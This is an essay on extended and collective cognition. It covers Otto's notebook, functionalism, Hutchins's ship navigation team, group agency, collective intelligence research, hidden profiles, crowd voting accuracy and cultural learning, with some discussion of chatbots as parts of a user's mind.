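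The button exists in the real game. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a player needs about 200 milliseconds to select it and that the shape then takes about 100 milliseconds to turn through 90 degrees. Imagining the same rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, before deciding where to put it. They call this an "epistemic action", one that changes the world in order to make a problem easier to solve. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because its only purpose is to fill the hole.

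Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases with what became known as the parity principle. Under this principle, a process in the outside world is part of someone's thinking if people would call it thinking without hesitation were it to happen inside the head. They therefore conclude that when Scrabble players shuffle the tiles on their rack until a word occurs to them, the shuffling is part of their thinking.

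One objection is that people can be separated from their tools, while they always have their brains with them. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy for this, but think it shows only that the connection between person and tool has to be reliable. An engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt can count on it, and brains also fail sometimes, through sleep, drink or injury.

### Otto's notebook

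Clark and Chalmers extend this argument from processes, such as rotating a shape, to beliefs, which they argue can also lie outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since people have many beliefs they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief and walked to a different place, although nothing inside his head would have been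 different before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook like memory. He rarely acts on matters it covers without consulting it. He can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. He wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it at the time. They are unsure whether belief requires this last feature, because people can pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing.

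Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, shows why the requirement of conscious acceptance is hard to drop. Anyone with a telephone could call directory assistance, get a number easily and trust the operator. If the other three conditions were enough, everyone with a phone would already have a correct belief about the number of every listed subscriber, which is absurd. Requiring conscious acceptance avoids this result, but conscious acceptance happens in the head. This gives the brain a special status, and it then seems more natural to call the notebook a tool that the brain uses.

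Brie Gertler objects in *The Narrow Mind* that the notebook affects what Otto does only through the conscious belief he forms when he reads it. If he misread "51st" as "53rd", he would still walk to 53rd Street. Inga's stored memory likewise has to come to mind before she acts on it, so Gertler accepts that, strictly speaking, only conscious thoughts, sensations and other currently active states belong to the mind, and stored memories count only in a derivative sense. This view is consistent, but it means that a mathematician has no beliefs, in the strict sense, about any theorem she isn't thinking of, which most people would find at least as odd as a belief stored in a notebook.

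Clark and Chalmers see no reason why one person's mind could not include part of someone else's, given enough trust, reliance and ease of access. Their example comes from a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. He and his wife Nell attended 36 college championship finals in a row, and she recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. Gertler thinks such cases count against the thesis. If Otto and a twin brother shared one notebook, a single entry would be a belief in two minds, and neither brother would have special access to his own beliefs.

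The argument about Otto is still about what belongs to one person's mind. Research on distributed cognition, such as Hutchins's study of a ship's navigation team, examines how people, instruments and established practices share the work, as *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains. If the argument about Otto failed, that would not affect this kind of research.

### Where thoughts get their meaning

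Philosophers also use "externalism" for a different claim, about meaning. In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated to XYZ. When someone on Earth thinks that water is wet, the thought is about H2O. His twin on the other planet, with the same things going on in his head, has a thought about XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

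Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that other people also help determine what a thought is about. A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints. If he had grown up in a community that used "arthritis" more broadly, the same brain state would have been a different belief, and possibly a true one.

Putnam's and Burge's cases depend on the history of a person or a word. Clark and Chalmers note that the twins on the two planets behave identically, whereas changing the address in Otto's notebook sends him to another street. They therefore call their own view "active" externalism. Rupert adds that neither thesis implies the other. A thought can be about water without containing any water. Putnam's and Burge's claim makes no difference to forecasts of what people or machines can do, because the twins have identical abilities.

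### From Martians to notebooks

Many philosophers had noticed that the parity principle sounds functionalist, since it looks at what a thing does and ignores what it is made of. In 2009 Mark Sprevak argued for a much tighter connection. If functionalism is true, he claimed, then people's minds really do extend into their notebooks. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A creature very different from humans could have a mind. A Martian might have green slime in place of neurons, feel pain that fades at a different rate and learn at a different speed.
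2. Functionalism can allow for such Martians only if it defines mental states coarsely enough to ignore these details.
3. One possible Martian stores its memories as ink marks inside its head. By a coarse standard, those marks are beliefs.
4. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same coarse role, and by the parity principle it doesn't matter that they are outside his skull.
5. So, if functionalism is true, the entries are beliefs.

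Sprevak applied the argument to more than notebooks. Akagi (2009) recounts that the same reasoning seems to give a visitor to a library beliefs corresponding to every book in it, and the owner of a graphing calculator knowledge of integral calculus. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, quotes another of Sprevak's examples, a program on his computer that works out dates in the Mayan calendar for the next 5,000 years. He has never run it and may not know it is there. But a Martian could have been born with the same program in its head, where it would presumably be part of the Martian's mind, so by the same reasoning the program on Sprevak's computer would be part of his. Sprevak found these results ridiculous and took them as evidence against functionalism. Functionalists must either accept that a mind extends to every library and hard disk within reach, or give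 up their theory.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions on the notebook would exclude the calendar program, but Sprevak replied that much of what goes on inside heads fails them too. For instance, people do not automatically accept what they imagine. Drayson answered that the conditions were meant only for beliefs, so imagination's failure to meet them is irrelevant. This preserves the case for counting Otto's notebook entries as beliefs, but defenders of extended cognition still have to find suitable conditions for every other kind of mental state.

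Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, says the mistake lies in the treatment of the Martian. Functionalism allows a creature with unusual insides to think, but it does not imply that everything in the creature's head is part of its thinking. Akagi gives the example of a stone, which would do no thinking even if it were in someone's skull. If the calendar program is not part of a mind while it sits unused on a desk, moving it into a Martian doesn't make it part of one. It might become part of the Martian's mind if it were closely connected to the Martian's memory and reasoning, but then it would no longer do the same job as the program on the desk.

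Another reply is to define each species' psychological states more finely. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* separates what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a belief. Human belief might require particular links to consciousness and deliberate judgement, which notebook entries may lack. Martians could still have minds, made up of states linked to each other in their own way. This answers Sprevak but loses part of functionalism's appeal, which was that a human and a Martian could both believe that it is raining. On this account, their states would be only loosely similar.

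Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, doubts that functionalism can settle whether thinking takes place partly in tools. We would first need an independent account of what makes a process cognitive, and we could then check whether a notebook satisfies that account without any help from functionalism. Wheeler agrees that such an account is still needed, but he and Clark disagree about where it should come from. Clark would rely on people's ordinary judgements about what counts as thinking, while Wheeler suspects that those judgements are biased towards what happens in the head and looks to science instead.

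Sprevak's argument, whether or not it succeeds, shows that functionalism and externalised intelligence are compatible. The best-known argument for putting part of the mind outside the head depends on the idea that the role matters and the material doesn't, which also makes machine minds plausible. Functionalism needs only the inputs and outputs of some system and leaves open where that system ends, although Wheeler notes that functionalists used to define mental states by their links to the senses and bodily movement, which suggests a boundary at the skin. The link between functionalism and externalised intelligence is looser than Sprevak thought, because, as Drayson points out, one can use the parity principle as a rule of thumb without believing that function defines every mental state. Still, someone who rejects functionalism because they believe thinking requires a living body, as Bishop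 and Nasuto do for consciousness, has a good reason to deny that thinking can take place in either notebooks or computers.

### Part of the mind, or a prop for it?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that depending on something is different from having it as a part. Thinking depends on a supply of blood, but nobody concludes that the heart thinks. Wheeler, who sets out their objection, accepts it and agrees that a tool could be indispensable to a task without being part of the thinking. But the parity principle requires more than dependence. The tool must do something that would count as thinking if it happened in the head. Pumping blood would not count even there, but storing an address and producing it when needed arguably would.

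Adams and Aizawa also suspect that only nerve cells actually do this kind of work. They expect distinctive processes to have distinctive underlying machinery, as in the eye. Light passes through the cornea and lens much as it passes through a camera, but the chemistry is special from the retina onwards, and they think cognition begins there. Wheeler's counterexample is a pair of enzymes that break down alcohol, one in fruit flies and one in vertebrates, which have unrelated structures and use different chemical reactions. This refutes the general expectation, but it doesn't show that memory has a second kind of machinery.

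Rupert offers an alternative, called embedded cognition, in which the brain does the thinking but relies on its surroundings far more than psychologists used to assume. Someone alone in a room with a friend can find the friend by looking for the only other living thing there, without comparing what he sees to a detailed mental picture of the friend's face. His surroundings make the task easier without becoming part of his mind. Rupert argues that embedded cognition explains everything extended cognition is supposed to explain, while requiring less change in how people think about minds.

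Rupert also draws on memory experiments. In one, people memorise a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that everyone has divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new couples. They learn that John is now with Mary more slowly than they would learn a pair of unfamiliar names, because the old pairing interferes. Someone who writes both lists down doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, people remembered a pair of words like "cow" and "ball" better if they had made up a sentence to connect them than if they had read someone else's. For someone reading from an open notebook, it would hardly matter who wrote the sentence. Rupert concludes that notebooks and memory are different kinds of thing, and that a definition of "memory" broad enough to cover both would be too general to explain anything.

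Wheeler asks what psychologists would make of a person whose memory was entirely inside the head but gained nothing from making up sentences. They would surely want to study this unusual memory rather than conclude that the person had none. So this benefit cannot be essential to memory, and its absence from notebooks proves little. The philosopher Mark Rowlands had worried that the dispute was a stalemate, in which each side assumes whichever version of functionalism suits it, coarse or fine. Wheeler believes his example breaks the stalemate in favour of the coarse version. He seems right about the ordinary word "memory", since people would say that someone who could recite any list after one hearing had a superb memory. But Rupert is also right that the regularities psychologists have found in learning and forgetting do not carry over to notebooks, and a science of memory is supposed to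 explain those regularities.

### Working with a chatbot

In an interview that Stephen Downes quoted in 2025, Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core". He says people will get used to having such extended minds as they adopt more personalised AI.

Most chatbots fall short of the standards for Otto's notebook. A user may consult one constantly and get answers with little effort, which satisfies two of the conditions. It is less clear that users accept the answers automatically, and this condition is a rather perverse standard, because the user who never questions an answer would come closest to having an extended mind. Any new answer fails the requirement that the user has accepted the information in the past. Dropping that requirement brings back Rupert's problem with directory assistance in a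 worse form, since a trusting user would count as already believing the chatbot's answer to every question she might ask. Notes that she wrote herself and retrieves through a chatbot are a better candidate for being part of her mind.

Working out a plan with the chatbot over a long exchange is more like playing Tetris than like Otto consulting his notebook. Her questions and the chatbot's replies shape each other, whereas Otto's notebook did not suggest where he might want to go. Drayson and Akagi both distinguish the claim that cognitive processes extend from the claim that beliefs do, and the first is easier to defend here. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new term for drawing and writing with generative AI, on the grounds that the software contributes while the person is still forming an intention.

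In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) also asked whether a chatbot can itself have an extended mind. They built "Digital Andy" from an older OpenAI language model and a searchable database of nearly a million words by Clark. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This resembles Otto's use of his notebook. With its default instructions and no database, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins, but with the database it correctly described the thought experiment.

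But the model also got this right without the database when instructed to impersonate Clark, so it must already have learned much of his work in training. Otto presumably cannot remember the museum's address at all. Otto also decides for himself when to open his notebook, while for Digital Andy the separate program starts every search. Smart and colleagues conclude that the system does not qualify as an extended AI. Many AI agents now start their own searches during a task, as Otto does. They also look up recent events and private files that were never in their training data, so what they retrieve often doesn't duplicate what they already learned.

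### Does anything measurable depend on the answer?

*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* cites a randomised experiment on essay writing. Students with help from ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students with help from a human expert, but they planned and checked their own work much less. Two psychologists who disagree about whether a chatbot is part of a student's mind could describe this result differently. One could say that part of the students' thinking had moved into the software, and the other that the students had left the work to a tool. Neither description changes the essay grades or predicts how the students would do in an exam without ChatGPT, which would have to be tested directly.

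Clark and Chalmers deny that the choice is merely verbal. They think it affects scientific research, because methods developed for studying the brain become useful for studying people together with their tools. That may be true, but researchers who prefer the embedded view can study the same interactions, as Rupert's example of the two friends shows. The choice probably matters more in ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, stealing it is closer to assault than to ordinary theft. But a court could treat the theft as serious simply because Otto can't manage without the notebook.

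Forecasters need only the facts about causal dependence. In Tetris, the button cuts the time for a rotation from about 1,000 milliseconds to about 300, and the player gains the same advantage whether or not the computer is part of her mind. Forecasters can also use facts about dependence to predict what happens when a tool fails. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who rely on generative AI will be vulnerable if the services become unavailable, for example in a power cut. A company could estimate that risk by switching off its AI tools for a day and counting the unfinished work, without deciding whether the tools are part of its employees' minds.

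For AI, it also matters how well the tool performs without the person. Otto's notebook can do nothing without Otto, so nobody needed to make that comparison in 1998. But a chatbot can draft an essay without a student, and an agent can look up a museum's address and book the tickets. If the agent does as well alone as with its user, the task no longer requires the user, even if the two formed a single extended mind while working together. If it does much worse alone, a forecaster has to work out what the user still contributes and whether a later model could supply it.

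## Can a group, an institution or a social network think?

If Otto's notebook is part of any mind, it is part of Otto's. The collective view needs a stronger case, in which several people complete a mental task that none of them completes alone. Edwin Hutchins found one in November 1980 aboard a US Navy ship. He was there to study the crew who ran the steam engines, but on a visit to the bridge he became interested in the team working out the ship's position. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats such a team as "a cognitive and computational system" in its own right.

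### How a navy team fixes a ship's position

For most of a voyage one person can do the navigation. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the work may exceed what one person can manage, and a team of up to ten takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describe the routine, which the team usually repeats every three minutes:

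1. One member announces over an intercom that it is time for the next sightings.
2. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, find three landmarks between them through a sight linked to the gyrocompass. For each landmark they read off a bearing, which is its direction in degrees.
3. They report the numbers to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter sets each number on a protractor with a long arm and draws a line on the chart, through the landmark and at that angle.
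5. The ship is where the lines cross. Another sailor has meanwhile measured the depth of the water.

Two lines would be enough to give a position. The third exposes mistakes, since three lines almost never meet at one point, and the small triangle they form grows when a bearing is wrong. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report that the teams they observed on several ships made surprisingly many errors but caught virtually all of them before the errors left the team. Promotion helps because novices start by reading bearings and later plot them, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong.

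Hutchins calls this computation because information passes from one medium to another in a regular way. The direction of a lighthouse becomes three digits, then a spoken phrase, a log entry, a setting on the protractor and a pencil line. Nobody has to do trigonometry, because drawing the lines on the chart solves the geometry. The observers don't need to think of their numbers as directions. The more senior members may understand everyone's job, but Keller and Bazerman note that no one person is ever aware of the whole process at once.

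Hutchins commits to no particular account of what happens inside the sailors' heads, so he can hold that the team computes without deciding whether brains do. But he thinks cognitive scientists mistook Turing's machine, which models a person working with pencil and paper, for a model of the person alone. He calls this a "category error" because it credits the brain with abilities that belong to someone working with tools and other people. In the same symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour inferred that computers might be good models of social systems but bad models of human minds. Hutchins's argument is a good objection to treating thought as the manipulation of written symbols. It is a much weaker objection to the computational view as a whole, since a brain could compute in some other way, and Hutchins himself used neural networks to simulate people.

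Hutchins's best evidence that a team can do more than carry out its members' plans is the case of a ship that lost an important navigational instrument to an engineering failure while entering a harbour. The team had to make up for the loss with extra calculations. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a rather chaotic search that ended in a stable new division of labour. The team made some of the changes deliberately, but much of the new arrangement arose as each man adjusted to whatever his neighbours were handing him. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

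The same study gives less support to the claim that navigation has to be collective. Hutchins gives one abstract description of the problem that covers both the navy's methods and those of traditional Micronesian navigators, who crossed the Pacific without charts or compasses by tracking stars and islands in their heads. This is another example of multiple realisability, since a team solves the problem in one case and largely a single trained mind in the other. Today a satellite receiver gives a position in moments without any sailors taking bearings, although it depends on satellites and ground stations that many people maintain. The fact that a team does a job now is therefore weak evidence that one machine could not do it later. In later work, Hutchins wrote that researchers should choose the boundary of the unit they study to suit the phenomenon, and that for some phenomena the skull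 is "exactly the correct boundary".

### Three judges who cannot agree with themselves

A navigation team processes information, but few people would say that it has opinions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that a court, a company or a political party can be a group agent, with beliefs and goals of its own. They start from a puzzle about voting, which Pettit takes from legal theory in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must decide whether a defendant has to pay for an injury. By law, he is liable only if his negligence caused the harm (p) and he owed the victim a duty of care (q).

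| | p: caused the harm? | q: duty of care? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but one majority accepts p, another accepts q, and a third rejects "p and q". If the court votes only on the verdict, the defendant is not liable, although a majority accepts each of the two grounds for finding against him. If it votes on each ground and derives the verdict from the results, he is liable, although only one judge in three thinks so. Majority voting cannot settle which procedure to use. The court needs an additional rule, and the verdict depends on that rule as well as on what the judges believe.

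A group's conclusion can differ even more from its members' views. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these points, so every point passes by two votes to one. If the group reasons from those votes, it will make a sacrifice that all its members oppose. Groups that never discuss their reasons can have the same problem over time, when their past decisions imply an answer to a new question that most members would reject.

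List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method avoids this problem in general. A method cannot guarantee a complete and consistent set of group views if it works for every combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. One way to avoid contradictions is to require more than a simple majority. With three connected propositions, a threshold above two thirds rules them out, but for three judges that means unanimity, so the court would often reach no view.

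Many groups choose to be consistent and sometimes overrule their members. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason" and counts groups that do it as agents, but denies that they have any collective consciousness. The argument relies on functionalism, because it treats a group's belief as whatever plays the role of a belief in what the group says and does.

The argument also assumes that members vote honestly. Judge A, who accepts p but thinks the defendant should go free, can vote "no" on p. The majority on p then disappears, and the court finds for the defendant. Someone who wants to predict this court would do better to study Judge A than to ask what a rational court would believe. The court's procedure still matters, since this strategy works under only one of the two rules, but a consistent public position can conceal ordinary bargaining. Pettit's examples show that a group's view can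 differ from the views of all its members, but whether it is useful to call a particular group an agent depends on how that group behaves.

### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this into a mathematical test. They begin with a detailed causal model of the individuals, including how each would respond if circumstances changed. They then write a simpler model in which the whole group is a single decision-maker. The simpler model is valid if the two keep agreeing when someone intervenes, for instance by changing what the members want:

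P(τ(V) after change y, detailed model) = P(V* after change ω(y), simple model)

Here V stands for everything that happens among the individuals, and τ translates it into the terms of the simple model, whose variables are V*. ω translates the change into the same terms. The equation has to hold for every change that ω can translate, so a simple model that only fits past behaviour may still not satisfy it.

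The group must also be rational in the simple model, which means that its decision in every situation maximises the expected value of the same utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Any behaviour meets this condition if all outcomes score the same, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the simple model, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if all its members follow fixed policies whatever happens around them.

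A common design for learning programs, called actor-critic, passes the test. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, while the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a one-step version the pair is equivalent to a single agent that does. A whole system can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has, simply because of how the parts fit together.

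They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, each country voting on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When countries adopted the median citizen's choice, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than when assuming pollution would not change. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, it was 95% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it was 9.3% higher. The citizens had the same kind of preferences throughout, so the voting rule determined how much their country behaved like a single agent.

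Jørgensen and colleagues intend the simulation as a proof of concept, and real governments are much messier. The test also concerns agency rather than competence, so a country could pass it perfectly while pursuing a ruinous policy.

### Are some groups generally smarter than others?

Psychologists measure the intelligence of individuals by giving them many different tests. People who do well on one tend to do well on the rest, and a statistical method called factor analysis summarises this tendency in a single number. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley and colleagues, 2010) applied the same approach to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next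 largest for 18%. The main factor in tests of individuals typically accounts for 30% to 50%. The groups then played draughts against a computer, and their performance had a correlation of 0.52 with their scores on the main factor. Its correlation with the average intelligence of their members was only 0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

A second study, with 152 groups of two to five, found a similar factor. Across both studies, groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, mostly because the women scored higher on reading emotions. Some people did a design task alone and others did it in groups. Intelligence predicted how well people did alone, but the average intelligence of a group's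 members did not significantly predict how well the group did.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from this research and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that even this was partly spurious, because a few groups that don't try will do badly on every task, which makes scores on different tasks correlate even if groups have no general ability. Groups tested under the same conditions may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members'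 individual skill did.

That much larger sample hasn't settled what the factor is. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, also analysed 22 studies with the same total numbers of people and groups, and they now favour three components, for memory, attention and reasoning, beneath the general factor. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on a separate task. The factor therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in that performance, well below what the original draughts result suggested. Only 366 of those groups were in studies that controlled for the members' own intelligence. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, most people without a relevant condition may score so near the top of the emotion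 test that it hardly separates them. The results also may not extend to people who work together online. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, attributes their performance mainly to the task and how they communicate.

The evidence supports the view that a group's organisation affects how well it does, and that its members' test scores predict its performance poorly. It gives weaker support to the idea that groups have a single general ability comparable to an individual's. None of it shows that groups do better than individuals, because the factor ranks groups only against other groups, so a group with an excellent score might still do worse than its best member working alone.

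### Facts that a group has but does not use

Groups can also fail by ignoring information that their own members hold. Imagine three people choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same four good things about Blake. Each also knows two equally good things about Avery, but no two people know the same ones. All three would vote for Blake, even though together they know six good things about Avery, which makes Avery the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

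Discussion does not reliably solve the problem, because it favours facts that everyone already knows. If each member of a group of three has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested groups of four students choosing a student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the information was split up in a way that hid his advantage. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 studies of this kind in 2012, covering more than 3,000 groups. They found that groups with information split this way, known as a hidden profile, were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

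The navigation team avoids this problem because its routine requires each observer to report what only he can see, and the plotter cannot finish without these reports. In an ordinary meeting, nobody has to share what only they know. The people may be equally able in both cases, and the difference is a short, simple procedure.

### What copying does to a crowd

A crowd can do well with hardly any organisation if its members make their mistakes independently. Suppose that eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and that the majority decides. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

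P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The total is about 0.753, so the majority is right about 75% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Majority voting can also make a group less accurate than its members. If eleven people are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

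If ten of the eleven copy the first person's answer, the group effectively has one vote, and its accuracy falls back to 60%. Much less copying does nearly as much damage. If only four people copy the first, five votes always match while the other six stay independent. When the five are right, the group needs just one more correct vote and almost always gets it. When they are wrong, all six others must be right, which happens less than 5% of the time. Overall, the group is right about 62% of the time. Because it still looks like eleven people in agreement, the majority will also seem far more trustworthy than it is.

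Real people only partly copy each other, and experiments suggest that the results depend on who can see whose answers. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate facts such as crime figures, and let some of them see the others' answers before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident. But in 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that influence improved the average estimate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, because people who started nearer the truth changed their minds less. Where one person was connected to all the rest, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

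Hutchins had reached a related result with simulated groups of neural networks, in which more communication was not always better. Networks that influenced each other strongly from the start could settle on a shared interpretation before the evidence had much effect on them.

### Social media as a mind

Social media platforms are a hard case for the collective view because they have some parts of a thinking system on an enormous scale. Posts serve as a memory, ranking algorithms direct attention, and replies can correct mistakes. But contributors do not share a task, and on most questions no one combines their answers into a result, as a ship's plotter combines three bearings into a position. The platforms also show people others' opinions before they have formed their own.

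Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the effect of that last feature in 2013 on a news site where users voted on each other's comments. They gave randomly chosen comments a single upvote as soon as they were posted. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than comments left alone, although they were no better. False downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users tended to cancel them.

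Better rules can produce better results from the same users. On the network X, users can propose corrections to misleading posts, and the site displays a correction only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. Agreement between people with different biases is better evidence than many similar votes, as the eleven voters illustrate. A social network can therefore carry out something like reasoning where someone has designed a procedure for it, but this doesn't mean that the whole network thinks.

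The philosopher Susan Schneider makes the larger claim, though for networks that include advanced AI. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues in four steps:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", meaning either better than people at everything or, like today's language models, extraordinary in some respects and deficient in others.
2. One or more such systems spread across the internet, work with the leading apps and search engines, and form a global brain. This is a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts keep adjusting to each other.
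3. People become nodes in it, both supplying information and receiving feedback. A phone is enough for this, without any implant.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first and third steps have already happened. She is less sure about the second, because such a system could have hidden capacities, but expects it to happen within five to ten years if present trends continue.

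Traffic apps fit her description of people as nodes quite well. Drivers' phones report their speed, the service works out where the delays are and reroutes other drivers, and their new routes change the traffic it measures next. This is distributed computation by Hutchins's standards, and no driver could do it alone, but it is very narrow. Affecting the system and responding to it doesn't make a driver part of a mind. Markets and ant colonies are also complex adaptive systems, so being one doesn't guarantee the kind of intelligence a brain has.

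The weak point of Schneider's argument is therefore the second step. Her abstract describes systems that "evolve goals and exhibit agential behaviors", which is a stronger claim than that their parts are connected. The causal test suggests that, to support this claim, researchers would have to find a goal that predicts how the whole network responds when someone changes the users' preferences or the ranking rules. The best candidate is probably a platform whose algorithm learns to keep people watching, because the users and the algorithm together might act as if they had that goal even though no user has it. Jørgensen and colleagues tested simulated countries, which are far simpler. Hidden capacities are a reason to investigate, but they are not evidence that the global brain already exists.

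### Has AI research been looking in the wrong place?

Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, argues that AI researchers were wrong from the start to treat the individual as the unit of intelligence. He says the field inherited from philosophers such as Locke and Kant the picture of an autonomous individual who reasons alone, and then set out to automate that individual. He sees this assumption clearly in the work of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and thinks neural network research kept it. He argues that it leads people to misunderstand language models, which he describes as statistical models of the human language on the Web, with intelligence that comes from "distributed cognition between humans and machines". He would rather see computers combine people's abilities, as the internet pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart proposed,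 than replace people.

Halpin is right that researchers usually score one model at a time on a fixed set of questions. Davis (2026) similarly objects in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* that such scores leave out how people and AI systems work together. But Halpin's charge oversimplifies the history. Before he worked on AI, Simon was known for *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how organisations help people with limited knowledge make decisions. Developers now also run AI models in large teams, which at least departs from the picture of a lone reasoner.

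Even if a language model owes its abilities to the people who wrote its training text, an open model copied onto a computer with no internet connection can still translate a letter or correct a program. Nobody else is contributing at that point, whereas the ship's crew cannot fix its position if an observer stops calling out bearings. Halpin's argument therefore does much more to explain where the intelligence came from, and who deserves credit for it, than to show that it cannot now operate in a single machine.

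## How much of human ability comes from culture?

A language model learns from what people have written, and people learn most of what they know from other people. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that humans have adapted to more habitats than any other land animal because they learn from one another. It describes cumulative culture, in which people copy a skill, a few of them improve it by design or luck, and the next generation starts from the improved version. After enough generations, ordinary people have skills that none of them could have invented alone.

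### Better brains, or more to learn?

Boyd and his co-authors grant that humans may be cleverer than other animals but think nobody is "nearly smart enough" to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) describe a bolder claim from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that humans dominate other creatures because of the products of culture.

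A cultural practice can contain knowledge that the people who follow it lack. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that small amounts of cyanide are too faint to taste but do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped some of the work would notice nothing wrong, so families stay healthy only if they keep to the tradition.

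The rival explanation is that individual brains improved. Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, which might give people better memory, faster learning and longer foresight in everything they do. Some archaeologists also propose a late "upgrade", perhaps to working memory, to explain why tools began to change much faster after more than a million years of hand axes. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and then return. A genetic change 100,000 years ago could explain why these signs appeared, but not easily why they then disappeared.

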